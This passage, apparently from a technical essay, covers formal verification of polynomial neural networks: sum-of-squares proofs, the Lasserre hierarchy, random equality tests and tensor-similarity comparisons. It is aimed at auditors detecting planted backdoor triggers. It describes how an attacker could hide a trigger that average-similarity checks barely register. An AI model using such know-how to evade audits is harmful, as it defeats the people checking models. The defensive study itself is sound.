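This is one of four inequalities called McCormick relaxations. The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so when both depend on the same input, their contributions can cancel. For (1 + x)(1 − x), two of these inequalities give upper bounds of 2(1 + x) and 2(1 − x). Their average is 2 for every x, which is half the interval bound. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses McCormick relaxations for the products that arise in differentiating a layered network, where earlier work had used plain intervals.

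*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) combines linear bounds with splitting. Its method, GenBaB, splits the range of a value inside the network instead of the range of a pixel. It handles many nonlinearities, including products, and calculates good splitting points in advance. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

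GenBaB's results on networks with products are mixed. On a recurrent network (an LSTM) with 64 hidden units, splitting raised the number of verified CIFAR-10 images from 9 to 14 out of 100. On a small two-layer image transformer, it raised the number from 11 to 65, where successful attacks show that at most 72 could be verified. But splitting only at the transformer's ReLUs already verified 63, so the products accounted for little of the improvement. None of the networks in these tests consists of products alone, so it is still unknown how GenBaB would do on the eighth-degree networks of 2022.

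*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) handles a simpler case, a network that multiplies the outputs of two ReLU branches. The paper adds the product as one quadratic constraint to an exact search over the ReLUs' on-off patterns.

Bounds on values inside polynomial networks are also useful in encrypted computing, where a server runs a network on data it can't read. The most common encryption scheme for this allows additions and multiplications but no ReLUs, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only within a chosen range. Outside that range, the polynomial grows rapidly and ruins the output. Engineers usually choose the ranges by running sample inputs, which can miss the inputs that push a value out of range, just as a test set can miss a trigger. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern,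 Manino and colleagues (2026) searched for such inputs by making small changes to ordinary images, and corrupted about 47% of the images for one CIFAR-10 network. They then computed ranges that provably hold for every input in a stated set, and built encrypted networks that can't overflow on that set.

### Small boxes do not add up to all inputs

Most of these experiments certify small boxes around test images. Covering every possible image this way would take far too many boxes. At ε = 2/255, each colour value can move by two steps in either direction, so a box contains at most 5 of the 256 levels for each input. With 3,072 inputs, covering every image takes at least (256/5)^3072 boxes, or about 10^5251. The experiment at this setting certified 165 boxes. Some boxes are also impossible to certify, because the network's answer changes inside them.

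A single box containing every image avoids the counting problem but makes the bound much looser. The gap between g and g_α can then reach 768α, about 4,000 times the limit at 2/255. Above degree two, α usually grows as well, because a larger box can include points where g curves more sharply.

A universal patch trigger is easier to rule out, since one resistant clean image is enough. If the auditor fixes that image and lets only a 3 by 3 square of greyscale pixels vary, there are nine inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and the gap is at most 2.25α. Halving each input's range gives 512 pieces and lowers the limit to 0.56α on each piece. Halving again gives 262,144 pieces with a limit of 0.14α, and a computer can check that many pieces of a nine-variable problem.

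### Proof by squares

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. For example,

2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½[(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + (y² + 3xy)²]

Expanding the squares confirms this. The first gives 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 11x²y² − 6xy³ + 9y⁴, and the second gives 9x²y² + 6xy³ + y⁴. The xy³ terms cancel, and half the total is the polynomial on the left.

Parrilo, in *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*, uses this example to show how a computer can find such an identity. List the products that could appear inside the squares, here x², y² and xy, as a vector v. Then look for a symmetric matrix G with vᵀGv equal to the polynomial. Matching coefficients fixes most of G, but x²y² can arise either as x² times y² or as xy times xy, which leaves one number λ free:

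| | x² | y² | xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x²** | 2 | −λ | 1 |
| **y²** | −λ | 5 | 0 |
| **xy** | 1 | 0 | 2λ − 1 |

The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some λ gives G no negative eigenvalues. Setting λ to 0 fails because the last diagonal entry is then −1. Any value from about 0.77 to 3 works, and λ = 3 gives the two squares above. Finding a matrix that satisfies linear equations and has no negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite program, the same type of problem used to bound a single layer on a box. *A geometric inequality for circle packings* works through the same quartic and credits the matrix method to Choi, Lam and Reznick.

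To bound a network's output, the auditor looks for the smallest number c for which c minus the output is a sum of squares. Because c enters the equations linearly, the problem remains a semidefinite program.

### A polynomial that squares can't bound

Hilbert showed in 1888 that every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares in only three cases: polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and fourth-degree polynomials in two variables. The quadratic case covers a single bilinear layer, where the search for squares amounts to the eigenvalue test. Two layers with three or more inputs fall outside these cases, so a non-negative polynomial may not be a sum of squares.

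The standard counterexample is due to Motzkin:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares. If it were, none of the squared polynomials could contain x³, because M has no x⁶ term. Then none could contain x² or x either, because M has no x⁴ or x² term, and the same goes for powers of y. Only x²y, xy², xy and 1 remain. The only way to form x²y² from these is to square xy, so the coefficient of x²y² couldn't be negative, but in M it is −3.

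The argument doesn't depend on the constant term, so adding a million to M wouldn't make it a sum of squares. *Minimizing Polynomial Functions* makes this point about the same polynomial without its constant, which never falls below −1 but isn't a sum of squares whatever constant is subtracted from it. A three-layer bilinear network can compute this output, and an auditor who relied on plain sums of squares would get no bound for it.

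Multiplying M by a suitable positive polynomial does lead to a proof:

(x² + y²)² M = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so dividing by (x² + y²)² shows that M isn't negative. JuMP is a software package for optimisation, and its documentation page *Sum-of-Squares Programming* notes that the same programs can find such proofs.

### The Lasserre hierarchy

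An auditor needs the bound only on a limited input set, which makes further proofs possible. Suppose the set consists of all inputs where g₁, …, g_m are non-negative. For the box from −1 to 1, these could be the polynomials 1 − xᵢ². To prove that p isn't negative on the set, it is enough to write

p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σ_m g_m

where every σ is a sum of squares. All the terms on the right are non-negative on the set. The earlier certificates for a single layer have this form, with constants as the multipliers of the constraints.

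Allowing multipliers of higher degree can close gaps that constants leave. On the box, −(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) never exceeds 1, but the basic semidefinite relaxation proves only 1.5. Write s for 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ and uᵢ for 1 − xᵢ². Then

4s = s² + (x₂ + x₃)²u₁ + (x₁ + x₃)²u₂ + (x₁ + x₂)²u₃ + u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃

On the box, no term on the right side is negative, so s isn't negative and the maximum is exactly 1. This identity also multiplies constraints together. A theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees that some algebraic proof of this general kind exists whenever a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution, but the proof's degree may be very high. Parrilo's method searches for proofs up to a chosen degree.

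The Lasserre hierarchy organises the search into levels. At level r, every term in the proof has degree at most 2r. The bound is sound at every level, and raising r can only improve it, because more proofs are allowed. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) sets out the standard convergence result, which rests on a theorem of Putinar. The bounds approach the true maximum as r grows if the set is bounded and its boundedness can be proved from the constraints. Adding the constraint that points lie in a ball containing the set ensures this.

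The theorem doesn't usefully limit how large r must be for a given network, but an auditor can sometimes tell that the bound is already exact. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test called flat truncation, which compares the ranks of matrices in the solver's output. If the test succeeds, the bound is exact, and the solver's output also gives inputs that reach it. When the bound is above the threshold, those inputs are real violations that the auditor can examine.

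### How large the matrices become

For a polynomial of degree 2r in n variables, the matrix has C(n + r, r) rows. With 256 inputs, that is 33,153 rows for two bilinear layers (degree 4) and about 1.9 × 10^8 for three (degree 8). At eight bytes per entry, it takes up 8.8 gigabytes for two layers and about 280 million gigabytes for three. The two-layer problem also has 186 million equations, one for each coefficient, and standard solvers solve a linear system of that size at every step.

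Sparse polynomials need much less memory. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) gives the example of a fourth-degree polynomial in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours in a chain. One 6 by 6 matrix for each neighbouring pair replaces the large matrix, and extra equations keep the matrices consistent on the variables they share. With 256 variables, this reduces the number of matrix entries from 1.1 billion to 9,180. On one of the paper's larger tests, the sparse method used 1.7 gibibytes of memory, compared with 160 for a dense version. A neural network supplies the polynomial's coefficients and learns from the certified bound, so the certificates apply to the polynomial and not to the network. As with single layers, sparsity helps less with image classifiers.

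Another way to save space is to treat the values between layers as extra variables. A two-layer network with 256 inputs and 256 hidden values is then a set of quadratic equations, and the first level of the hierarchy needs a matrix with only 513 rows, but the bound is weaker. For example, if y = 2x² − 1 and z = 2y² − 1, with x between −1 and 1, the first level gives no upper bound on z, because nothing in it limits y². Adding the constraint that y lies between −1 and 1 gives the exact maximum of 1. The auditor therefore has to bound each layer's values before starting on the next layer.

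Most work of this kind has dealt with ReLU and similar networks. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) describes each nonlinearity with quadratic inequalities and uses semidefinite programming to find a matrix that proves the network safe. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that semidefinite methods scale worse than linear ones. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports the tightest bounds among the methods it compares on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs each.

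Azuma and colleagues prove that the second level is exact for some ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their result requires each unit that can be either on or off within the input box to share inputs with at most one other such unit, and further conditions limit how they share them. Ordinary image classifiers don't meet this requirement.

The patch problem is small enough for sums of squares even without exploiting sparsity. With nine free pixels, the main matrix has 55 rows for a two-layer network and 715 for a three-layer one. The auditor can also write out the polynomial in full, since it has only 24,310 coefficients even at degree eight. If the bound for a two-layer network is too loose, the auditor can move up to the third or fourth level of the hierarchy, where the matrix has 220 or 715 rows. The auditor would need a separate proof for every position of the patch.

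### Checking the proofs

Branch and bound and sums of squares both prove that an output stays within a limit at every point of a set. The homotopy method of Alexandr and colleagues gives exact distances, but only for very small networks. Branch and bound can handle more inputs than a dense sum-of-squares program if the box is small or the first bound is good. It can also find a concrete counterexample, but it works poorly when the limit is very close to the true maximum. In the example with a maximum of 3, splitting gives bounds of 4, 3.25 and 3.0625 but never reaches 3, whereas one sum-of-squares identity proves the bound of 3 exactly.

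The proofs also differ in how easy they are for someone else to check. A branch-and-bound proof is a list of pieces, possibly millions of them, and the checker must confirm that they cover the set and recompute the bound on each. Checking a sum-of-squares proof means multiplying out a single identity.

Solvers return decimal approximations, and an identity that is only nearly true proves nothing. In the quartic example, all the eigenvalues of G are positive at λ = 1, so a small rounding error does no harm, and the auditor can round a computed value of 1.0000003 to 1. At λ = 3, one eigenvalue is zero, and a value of 3.0000003 would make it negative. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes software that rounds the solver's matrix to exact fractions, which is guaranteed to work when all the eigenvalues are safely above zero. An auditor can often meet this condition by claiming a slightly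 weaker bound.

Branch-and-bound tools make rounding errors throughout their calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests verifiers whose developers claim they are sound, in some cases explicitly under floating-point arithmetic, and disputes that these claims hold for deployed networks. Part of the difficulty is that a deployed network also rounds its calculations, so it doesn't compute exactly the function in the proof. For the same reason, a sum-of-squares proof needs an added allowance for the deployed network's rounding, even if its identity about the polynomial is exact.

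Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, automate the whole process of producing an exact proof. A language model generates an approximate sum of squares, a numerical method refines it, and the result is converted into exact fractions. Lean then verifies the identity, so nobody has to trust the language model or the numerical method. Their 522 test problems have up to 10 variables, one more than the nine-pixel patch, but they require proving non-negativity everywhere, without the limits on the inputs that an auditor would add.

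## Bounding the difference from a trusted network

An auditor sometimes has a trusted network g to compare with the new network f, such as the version from before a contractor fine-tuned it or before someone compressed it. If g's margin is at least 2 on the whole input set, and the two margins never differ by more than 1.5 there, then f's margin is always at least 0.5. A bound on the difference can therefore extend g's guarantees to f. The comparison doesn't detect faults in g itself, so f can inherit a trigger from g and still pass.

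### Testing exact equality at random points

In the easiest case, f is supposed to compute exactly the same function as g. A supplier might have reordered the hidden units or merged some matrices to make the network run faster. The difference f − g should then be the zero polynomial, and the auditor can check this by evaluating both networks at a random input.

Random testing can't rule out a trigger in a single network, but it can check whether two networks are equal, because a nonzero polynomial is zero almost nowhere. *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) gives the Schwartz–Zippel lemma in a form that bounds the chance of missing a difference. If f − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree D, and each input entry is drawn at random from a finite set of N numbers, then f − g comes out as zero with probability at most D/N. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are drawn from the whole numbers 0 to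 9, x₁² − x₂² is zero only when they match, which happens for 10 of the 100 pairs, and the lemma's limit is 2/10. A three-layer network has degree 8, so if the auditor draws from a billion numbers, the chance of missing a difference is at most 8 in a billion, however many inputs the network has. Testing a second random point reduces that chance to below 10^-16.

This probability comes from the auditor's own random choice, which an attacker can't predict or exploit. The error is also one-sided because equal polynomials always pass, as *Constant-Depth Arithmetic Circuits for Linear Algebra Problems* (2024) explains. If f and g pass, then apart from that tiny chance of error, they agree on every input, including any that contains a trigger.

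The auditor must use exact arithmetic, since rounding can make equal polynomials look different. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026), which applies the same lemma to formulas from causal inference, evaluates them in exact fractions for this reason. Computers store network weights as binary fractions, so an auditor can evaluate a network exactly too. The number of digits roughly doubles with each layer, which is no problem for a three-layer network.

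Inequality is harder to check than equality, even for a single number. Suppose a short program uses additions, subtractions and multiplications to compute a whole number with exponentially many digits. A randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the number is zero, as *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) notes. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) proves an upper bound for deciding whether it is positive, but that bound still relies on an oracle for the class PP, which can tell whether more than half of exponentially many computations succeed. Only very deep networks produce numbers that long. At a depth of three, the sign of an output at one input is easy to find, and the hard part is covering all inputs.

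Approximate equality is a question of this harder kind, because asking whether f and g stay within ε of each other on an input set includes the threshold question as the special case where g always outputs zero. The problem is therefore NP-hard for networks with two or more bilinear layers. For ReLU networks, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding an input where two networks differ by ε or more is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out a gap in the part of that proof showing the problem is in NP, and shows that finding an input on which the two networks choose different classes is also NP-complete.

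Fine-tuning, compressing or rounding a network changes its function at least slightly, so the auditor usually needs to bound the difference rather than test for equality.

### Comparing two networks layer by layer

A natural measure of the difference is the Frobenius norm of one weight tensor minus the other. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the inner product of the two tensors, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Then

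‖f − g‖² = ⟨f, f⟩ − 2⟨f, g⟩ + ⟨g, g⟩

so three inner products are enough. The tensors of a deep network are too large to write out, but the Gram recursion of Dooms and colleagues computes the inner products from the small matrices of each layer, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues spell it out for bilinear layers.

It rests on a simple fact about tables of products. If one table has entries aᵢbⱼ and another has entries cᵢdⱼ, their inner product is (a·c)(b·d), so there is no need to fill in either table. In the second layer, the factors are combinations of first-layer outputs, and their dot products have to take into account how much those outputs overlap. A matrix G, called the Gram matrix, keeps track of this. It starts as the identity matrix on the lifted input (1, x), which is the input with a constant 1 in front. Each layer then updates it in three steps:

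1. Four matrix products compare the layer's factors in f with those in g: LL = L_f G L_gᵀ, RR = R_f G R_gᵀ, LR = L_f G R_gᵀ and RL = R_f G L_gᵀ.
2. Two entrywise products combine them: LL ⊙ RR and LR ⊙ RL.
3. One contraction gives the next Gram matrix: G = ½ D_f (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) D_gᵀ.

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is ⟨f, g⟩. The term LR ⊙ RL appears because swapping L and R doesn't change the function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that symmetrising one of the two networks is enough, so two entrywise products suffice.

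The printed formula leaves out the factor ½. The factor cancels in a cosine, but an auditor computing a norm has to put it back. Without it, a three-layer inner product comes out 128 times too large, and the norm about 11 times too large.

For a small example, let the trusted network compute g(x) = x₁²x₂². Its first layer outputs x₁² and x₂², and its second layer multiplies them, with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1). The new network f is identical except that its second layer has L = (1, 0.1), so it computes

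f(x) = (x₁² + 0.1x₂²)x₂² = x₁²x₂² + 0.1x₂⁴

In the first layer, L, R and D are all identity matrices. All four matrix products are then the identity, and so is half the sum of the two entrywise products, so G doesn't change. In the second layer every quantity is a single number:

| Pair | LL | RR | LR | RL | LL × RR | LR × RL | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g with g | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
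| f with g | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| f with f | 1.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

This gives ‖f − g‖² = 0.51 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.01, so the norm of the difference is 0.1. That is correct, because the difference is 0.1x₂⁴ and its tensor has a single non-zero entry of 0.1.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the depth and to the cube of the width. With a width of 256 throughout, each layer needs eight multiplications of 256 by 256 matrices. Three layers take about 400 million scalar multiplications, which a laptop finishes in under a second.

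### From a tensor difference to a bound on outputs

The norm of the difference limits how far apart the two outputs can be at any input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't state this bound, but we can derive it from the definitions. Let n be the degree of the networks. The value f(x) − g(x) is a sum in which each entry of the tensor difference multiplies a product of n entries of (1, x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is at most the length of the list of tensor entries times the length of the list of products. The first length is ‖f − g‖. The second is |(1, x)|ⁿ, because the sum of the squared products factorises into n copies of 1 + x₁² + x₂² + …. Therefore

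|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ · |(1, x)|ⁿ

This inequality holds for every input. For networks with several outputs, the left side is the length of the vector of differences. To bound the change in the margin between two classes, the auditor subtracts one class's row of the last D from the other's and runs the recursion on the result.

The small example has no constant input, so the bound is 0.1|x|⁴. It can't be improved, because the input (0, r) makes the outputs differ by exactly 0.1r⁴.

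The bound gets much looser as the degree rises, because it multiplies the norm of the difference between the tensors by the input's length raised to that degree. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels typically has a length of about 10, so the factor is about 10^2 for one layer and 10^8 for three. To guarantee using this bound that the outputs of two three-layer networks differ by less than 1, the auditor would need their tensors to differ by less than 10^-8. If the set has to include an all-white image, the three-layer factor rises to about 4 × 10^11. Rounding can also hide a relative difference of about 10^-8, because double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits and the calculation subtracts nearly equal inner products, so the auditor may again need exact fractions.

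The bound is exact when the difference is a constant times a power of a single weighted sum, such as 0.1x₂⁴, but it can be far too large when the difference spreads over many directions. For degree 2, the worst case is the identity matrix. With 256 inputs, its Frobenius norm is 16, but its output is never more than 1 on inputs of length 1. Kozhasov and Tonelli-Cueto (2022), in *Probabilistic bounds on best rank-one approximation ratio*, work out how large this gap can get at higher degrees. By their formulas, for degree 8 and 257 entries in the lifted input, the Frobenius norm is at most about 3 × 10^8 times the true maximum, and for some symmetric tensors it is at least 100,000 times the true maximum. A simple backdoor that responds to one pattern is close to a power of a single weighted sum. The many small changes that come with retraining may be closer to the spread-out case, and then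 the bound would make a harmless update look dangerous.

The auditor can tighten the bound without extra computation. The factor |(1, x)|ⁿ scales every coefficient as if its term had the highest degree. Suppose inputs have length at most R. If the auditor divides the inputs by R and multiplies the weights that read them by R, the functions stay the same, but each coefficient is multiplied by R raised to the degree of its term. The recursion then starts with a Gram matrix whose first diagonal entry is 1 and whose other diagonal entries are R². The lifted input now has length at most √2, so the last factor is at most 2^(n/2), or 16 at degree 8.

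Suppose two three-layer networks differ only by the linear term 0.000001x₁, and R is 10. Symmetrisation spreads this term evenly over eight entries of the tensor, so the norm of the difference is about 0.00000035. The original bound is then about 37 and the rescaled bound is about 0.000057, while the true maximum difference is 0.00001. Rescaling should help with networks like the three-layer classifier of Dooms and colleagues, whose first two layers are nearly linear, but it doesn't help with differences in the terms of highest degree.

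For one bilinear layer without biases, the eigenvalues of an interaction matrix give the exact maximum of the difference on a ball, because the difference of two such layers is also quadratic. None of the above is necessary in that case.

### What truncation removes

Compression is one case where the auditor knows how f came from g. Dooms and colleagues compress a network by orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation (ODT). ODT starts at the input and rewrites each layer so that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, passing whatever is left over to the next layer. It then works back from the output, computing a Gram matrix for each connection between layers. The eigenvectors of this matrix are hidden directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much its direction contributes to the squared norm of the whole network's tensor. Finally, ODT drops the directions with the smallest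 eigenvalues.

The truncated network f is guaranteed to satisfy ‖f − g‖ ≤ ε‖g‖ if each connection loses at most a fraction ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of its total. The denominator is the number of times the truncated connections occur when the network is unfolded into a tree, which is 15 for three layers. For an error of 1%, each connection in a three-layer network may therefore lose at most about 7 parts in a million.

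The total here should be the plain sum of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, which are already squared singular values. The standard proof that Dooms and colleagues follow requires this sum, but they write the condition in terms of the squared Frobenius norms of the Gram matrices, which squares the eigenvalues again. Suppose a connection has one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1. The hundred small ones make up half of the connection's squared norm, and dropping them causes a relative error of 71%, but they account for only 1% of the squared Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix.

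Their three-layer house-number network, with a width of 256, reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network and 23% for a purely linear one. When they analysed each layer separately, the connections seemed to use between 83 and 229 effective dimensions. With ODT, which takes the whole network into account, the figure was between 2 and 13. This explains how they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Removing 90% caused a small drop.

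The worst-case bound is very loose for this network at such levels of truncation. If the tensor has norm 1 and ε is 1%, the original bound allows the outputs to differ by about a million for an image of length 10. As with dropped eigenvalues in a single layer, a trigger could depend on the directions that truncation removes. Dooms and colleagues also noticed that the loss dipped after they removed about 90% of the dimensions. They suggest that the network might consist of a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail would then do harm but removing all of it would help, which means that the tail would affect the outputs.

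An auditor who can certify the truncated network doesn't need to bound its difference from the original, because they can simply deploy the truncated network and discard the original.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) places truncation in a wider theory of replacing a network with a simpler one. A replacement may match the whole network to within a tolerance ε or, more strictly, match every part to within ε. The theory leaves the choice of distance open, so the result is a guarantee for every input only if the distance measures the worst case. Errors in the parts also compound across layers. If each layer of a three-layer network without biases is 1% too strong, the output is about 7% too large (1.01⁷), because the first layer's outputs enter the result to the fourth power and the second layer's to the second. Gauderis and colleagues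 suggest that tensor networks could make such distances practical to compute, and describe the evidence so far as early results.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same inner products to measure similarity instead of bounding a difference. Their measure, tensor similarity, is ⟨f, g⟩ divided by the product of the two norms. This is the cosine of the angle between the two weight tensors, so it ranges from −1 to 1. For the small example it is 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.51), or about 0.99.

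They prefer a version that has a direct meaning in terms of outputs. Suppose all inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a single bilinear layer without biases, the average product of two outputs with interaction matrices Q_f and Q_g is

2⟨Q_f, Q_g⟩ + tr(Q_f) tr(Q_g)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula comes from averaging products of four input entries, which gives zero unless the entries match up in pairs. Each pair can link an entry from f with one from g, which is possible in two ways, or f's two entries can match each other while g's do the same. Using this average in place of the plain inner product is what they call the Gaussian metric. At higher degrees there are more terms of the same kind.

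Real data doesn't follow a normal distribution, so the researchers tested how much this matters. They trained small one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on that data. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. In that data the fourth number is never the right answer, so many of the network's weights hardly affect its outputs, but they still count towards tensor similarity. The same can be true of weights that process an unused corner of a photograph, and an auditor wants those to count because an attacker can use them to hide a trigger.

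### Equal functions with different tensors

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove their central guarantee, that tensor similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other, by symmetrising the tensor over every ordering of the input copies. For one bilinear layer, this only requires using the interaction matrices, and the guarantee holds in full.

For deep networks, the recursion symmetrises only one layer at a time, and the guarantee holds in only one direction. A similarity of 1 still implies that the functions are proportional, because symmetrising a layer never changes what it computes. But proportional functions, even identical ones, can have a similarity below 1.

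The similarity between two networks that compute the same function can be as low as 0. Suppose g computes x₁²x₂² by multiplying x₁² by x₂², and h computes it by squaring x₁x₂. The recursion gives ⟨g, g⟩ = ½ and ⟨h, h⟩ = ¼, but ⟨g, h⟩ = 0 because the non-zero entries of the two tensors are in different places. The similarity is therefore 0, the same as for two functions with nothing in common. The worst-case bound allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.87|x|⁴, although they are always equal. The true average over normally distributed inputs would give a similarity of 1, but the layer-by-layer recursion doesn't compute that average for deep networks.

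*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. Two networks, each with two squaring layers, compute the same pair of outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One starts by squaring x₁ and x₂, the other by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The recursion gives them a similarity of 4/√96, or about 0.41. Neither network has a spare unit that could explain the low similarity. Each squaring layer, taken separately with the weights around it, is the only way to compute its part of the function, apart from reordering and rescaling units.

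Comparing the weights directly is no safer. Usevich and colleagues prove that when a squaring network has at least two outputs and its layers never get wider, almost every choice of weights gives the same function as only finitely many others, again not counting reordering and rescaling. But after adding a single unit to any hidden layer, infinitely many choices give the same function. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) regard the question of which weights give the same function as essentially settled for networks whose units raise their inputs to a single high power, which excludes squaring.

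For deep networks, a similarity below 1 may be a false alarm. If the auditor suspects that two networks are equal, evaluating both at one random point is a better test. Even a similarity of exactly 1 isn't enough to prove a claim about a threshold, because f could be 1,000 times g. That scaling wouldn't change which class a classifier picks, but a feature that stayed below its threshold in g could exceed it in f.

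### A backdoor between two checkpoints

The backdoor experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoids these complications because the network has only one bilinear layer. They trained the network on clean house numbers, then on data that included the black diamond. They saved copies of the network (checkpoints) during training and compared every pair. Their separation score is the average similarity of checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity of checkpoints on opposite sides.

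| What they compared | Data needed | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on stamped images | Images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Tensor slice for class 9 | None | 0.43 |
| Whole tensor | None | 0.24 |
| Raw weight matrices | None | 0.15 |
| Outputs on clean images | Clean images | 0.09 |

The slice for class 9 is the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9. An auditor wouldn't know which class to examine, but could compute all ten slices. Comparing the raw weights also gives some signal here, because all the checkpoints come from one training run and their hidden units stay in the same order. That comparison wouldn't work between separately trained networks.

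Someone who receives only the finished network has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with, and if the attacker poisoned the data from the start, no clean checkpoint exists. The experiment also doesn't set a threshold score for calling a network suspicious, or measure how often harmless networks would exceed it.

Harmless training can produce the same kind of signal. In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the same type of network on the digits 0 to 4, then added the remaining digits one at a time. They continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s, and finally put them back. The class 9 slices from stages with 9s in the training data were orthogonal to those from stages without them (similarity of about 0). Learning to recognize real 9s therefore changes the slice drastically, even without a planted trigger. The slice from the control stage stayed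 similar to the one before it, so the method doesn't react to all further training.

A third experiment used modular addition, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they learn the general rule. The weight tensor kept changing after the network reached perfect accuracy on new examples. A contractor who fine-tunes a network on new photographs for legitimate reasons would probably also cause a visible change.

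They also took the difference between two checkpoints of another network, from before and after it learned to read nines, and compared that difference with the first network's tensor. This comparison identified the same stages, although the second network had started from different random weights. An auditor could search for a known kind of change this way, but would need an example of a new trigger to search for it.

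### Small on average, large somewhere

For language models, a commenter in an online discussion of the method raised the opposite worry. Tensor similarity has no built-in notion of which inputs matter, so much of the dissimilarity between two language models might come from how they behave on random strings. One of the researchers replied that showing such differences was "a feature (not a bug)", and added that the general formula lets users choose another metric, for example one based on the covariance of a dataset they care about. (They also ran the measure on checkpoints of a small two-layer language model.)

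The reply is right that an auditor looking for triggers should include random strings in the average, since a trigger may well look like one. But each input still has little weight in the average. Changing the metric to match a dataset gives unusual inputs even less weight, and an attacker would choose the trigger from among those.

If we add 0.01(v·x)², where v is a unit vector, to one output of a one-layer network whose tensor has norm 1, the tensor changes by 0.01. The plain tensor similarity between the old and new networks is therefore at least 0.9999. Over normally distributed inputs, the mean squared change in that output is 0.01² × 3 = 0.0003, so a typical change is about 0.017. But when v·x = 10, the output changes by 1. As with the small eigenvalue dropped from a single layer, turning 100 border pixels white can be enough to cause this change.

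The gap widens with depth. A three-layer network can contain the term 10^-8 (v·x)⁸, whose typical size over normally distributed inputs is about 0.000014 but which reaches 1 when v·x = 10. An attacker who knows that the auditor will check average similarity can therefore change that average very little and still get a large effect from an input of moderate length.

For one layer, the auditor can find such a change exactly. The difference between the two interaction matrices has an eigenvalue of 0.01 with eigenvector v. The eigenvalue gives the largest possible change, 0.01R² on a ball of radius R, and the eigenvector gives the pattern that causes it. For three layers, the bound from the Frobenius norm is also correct, and for this term it is close to the actual largest change. But a legitimate update to the weights can change the tensor by far more than 10^-8, and the auditor can't tell from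 the bound alone whether the change is spread harmlessly over many directions or concentrated in one.

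## What a low degree says about rare outputs

An auditor may be able to prove that a feature rarely exceeds its threshold even when they can't prove that it never does. Such a bound holds for any weights, including ones an attacker chose, but only for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution.

### Small almost everywhere, large on the rest

Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A ReLU unit that computes x₁ − 6 and replaces negative results with zero is silent on all but about one input in a billion. A large enough weight can make its output on those few inputs as big as an attacker likes. A low-degree polynomial can't behave this way, because of an inequality called hypercontractivity. Write ‖f‖_q for the q-th root of the average of |f|^q, so that ‖f‖₂ is the root mean square of the output. For every polynomial f of degree at most d and every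 q ≥ 2,

‖f‖_q ≤ (q − 1)^(d/2) ‖f‖₂

*Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020) states this inequality as a standard tool. The same inequality holds for any coefficients and any number of inputs. High powers of the output give extra weight to rare, large values, so the inequality limits how large those values can be and how often they can occur.
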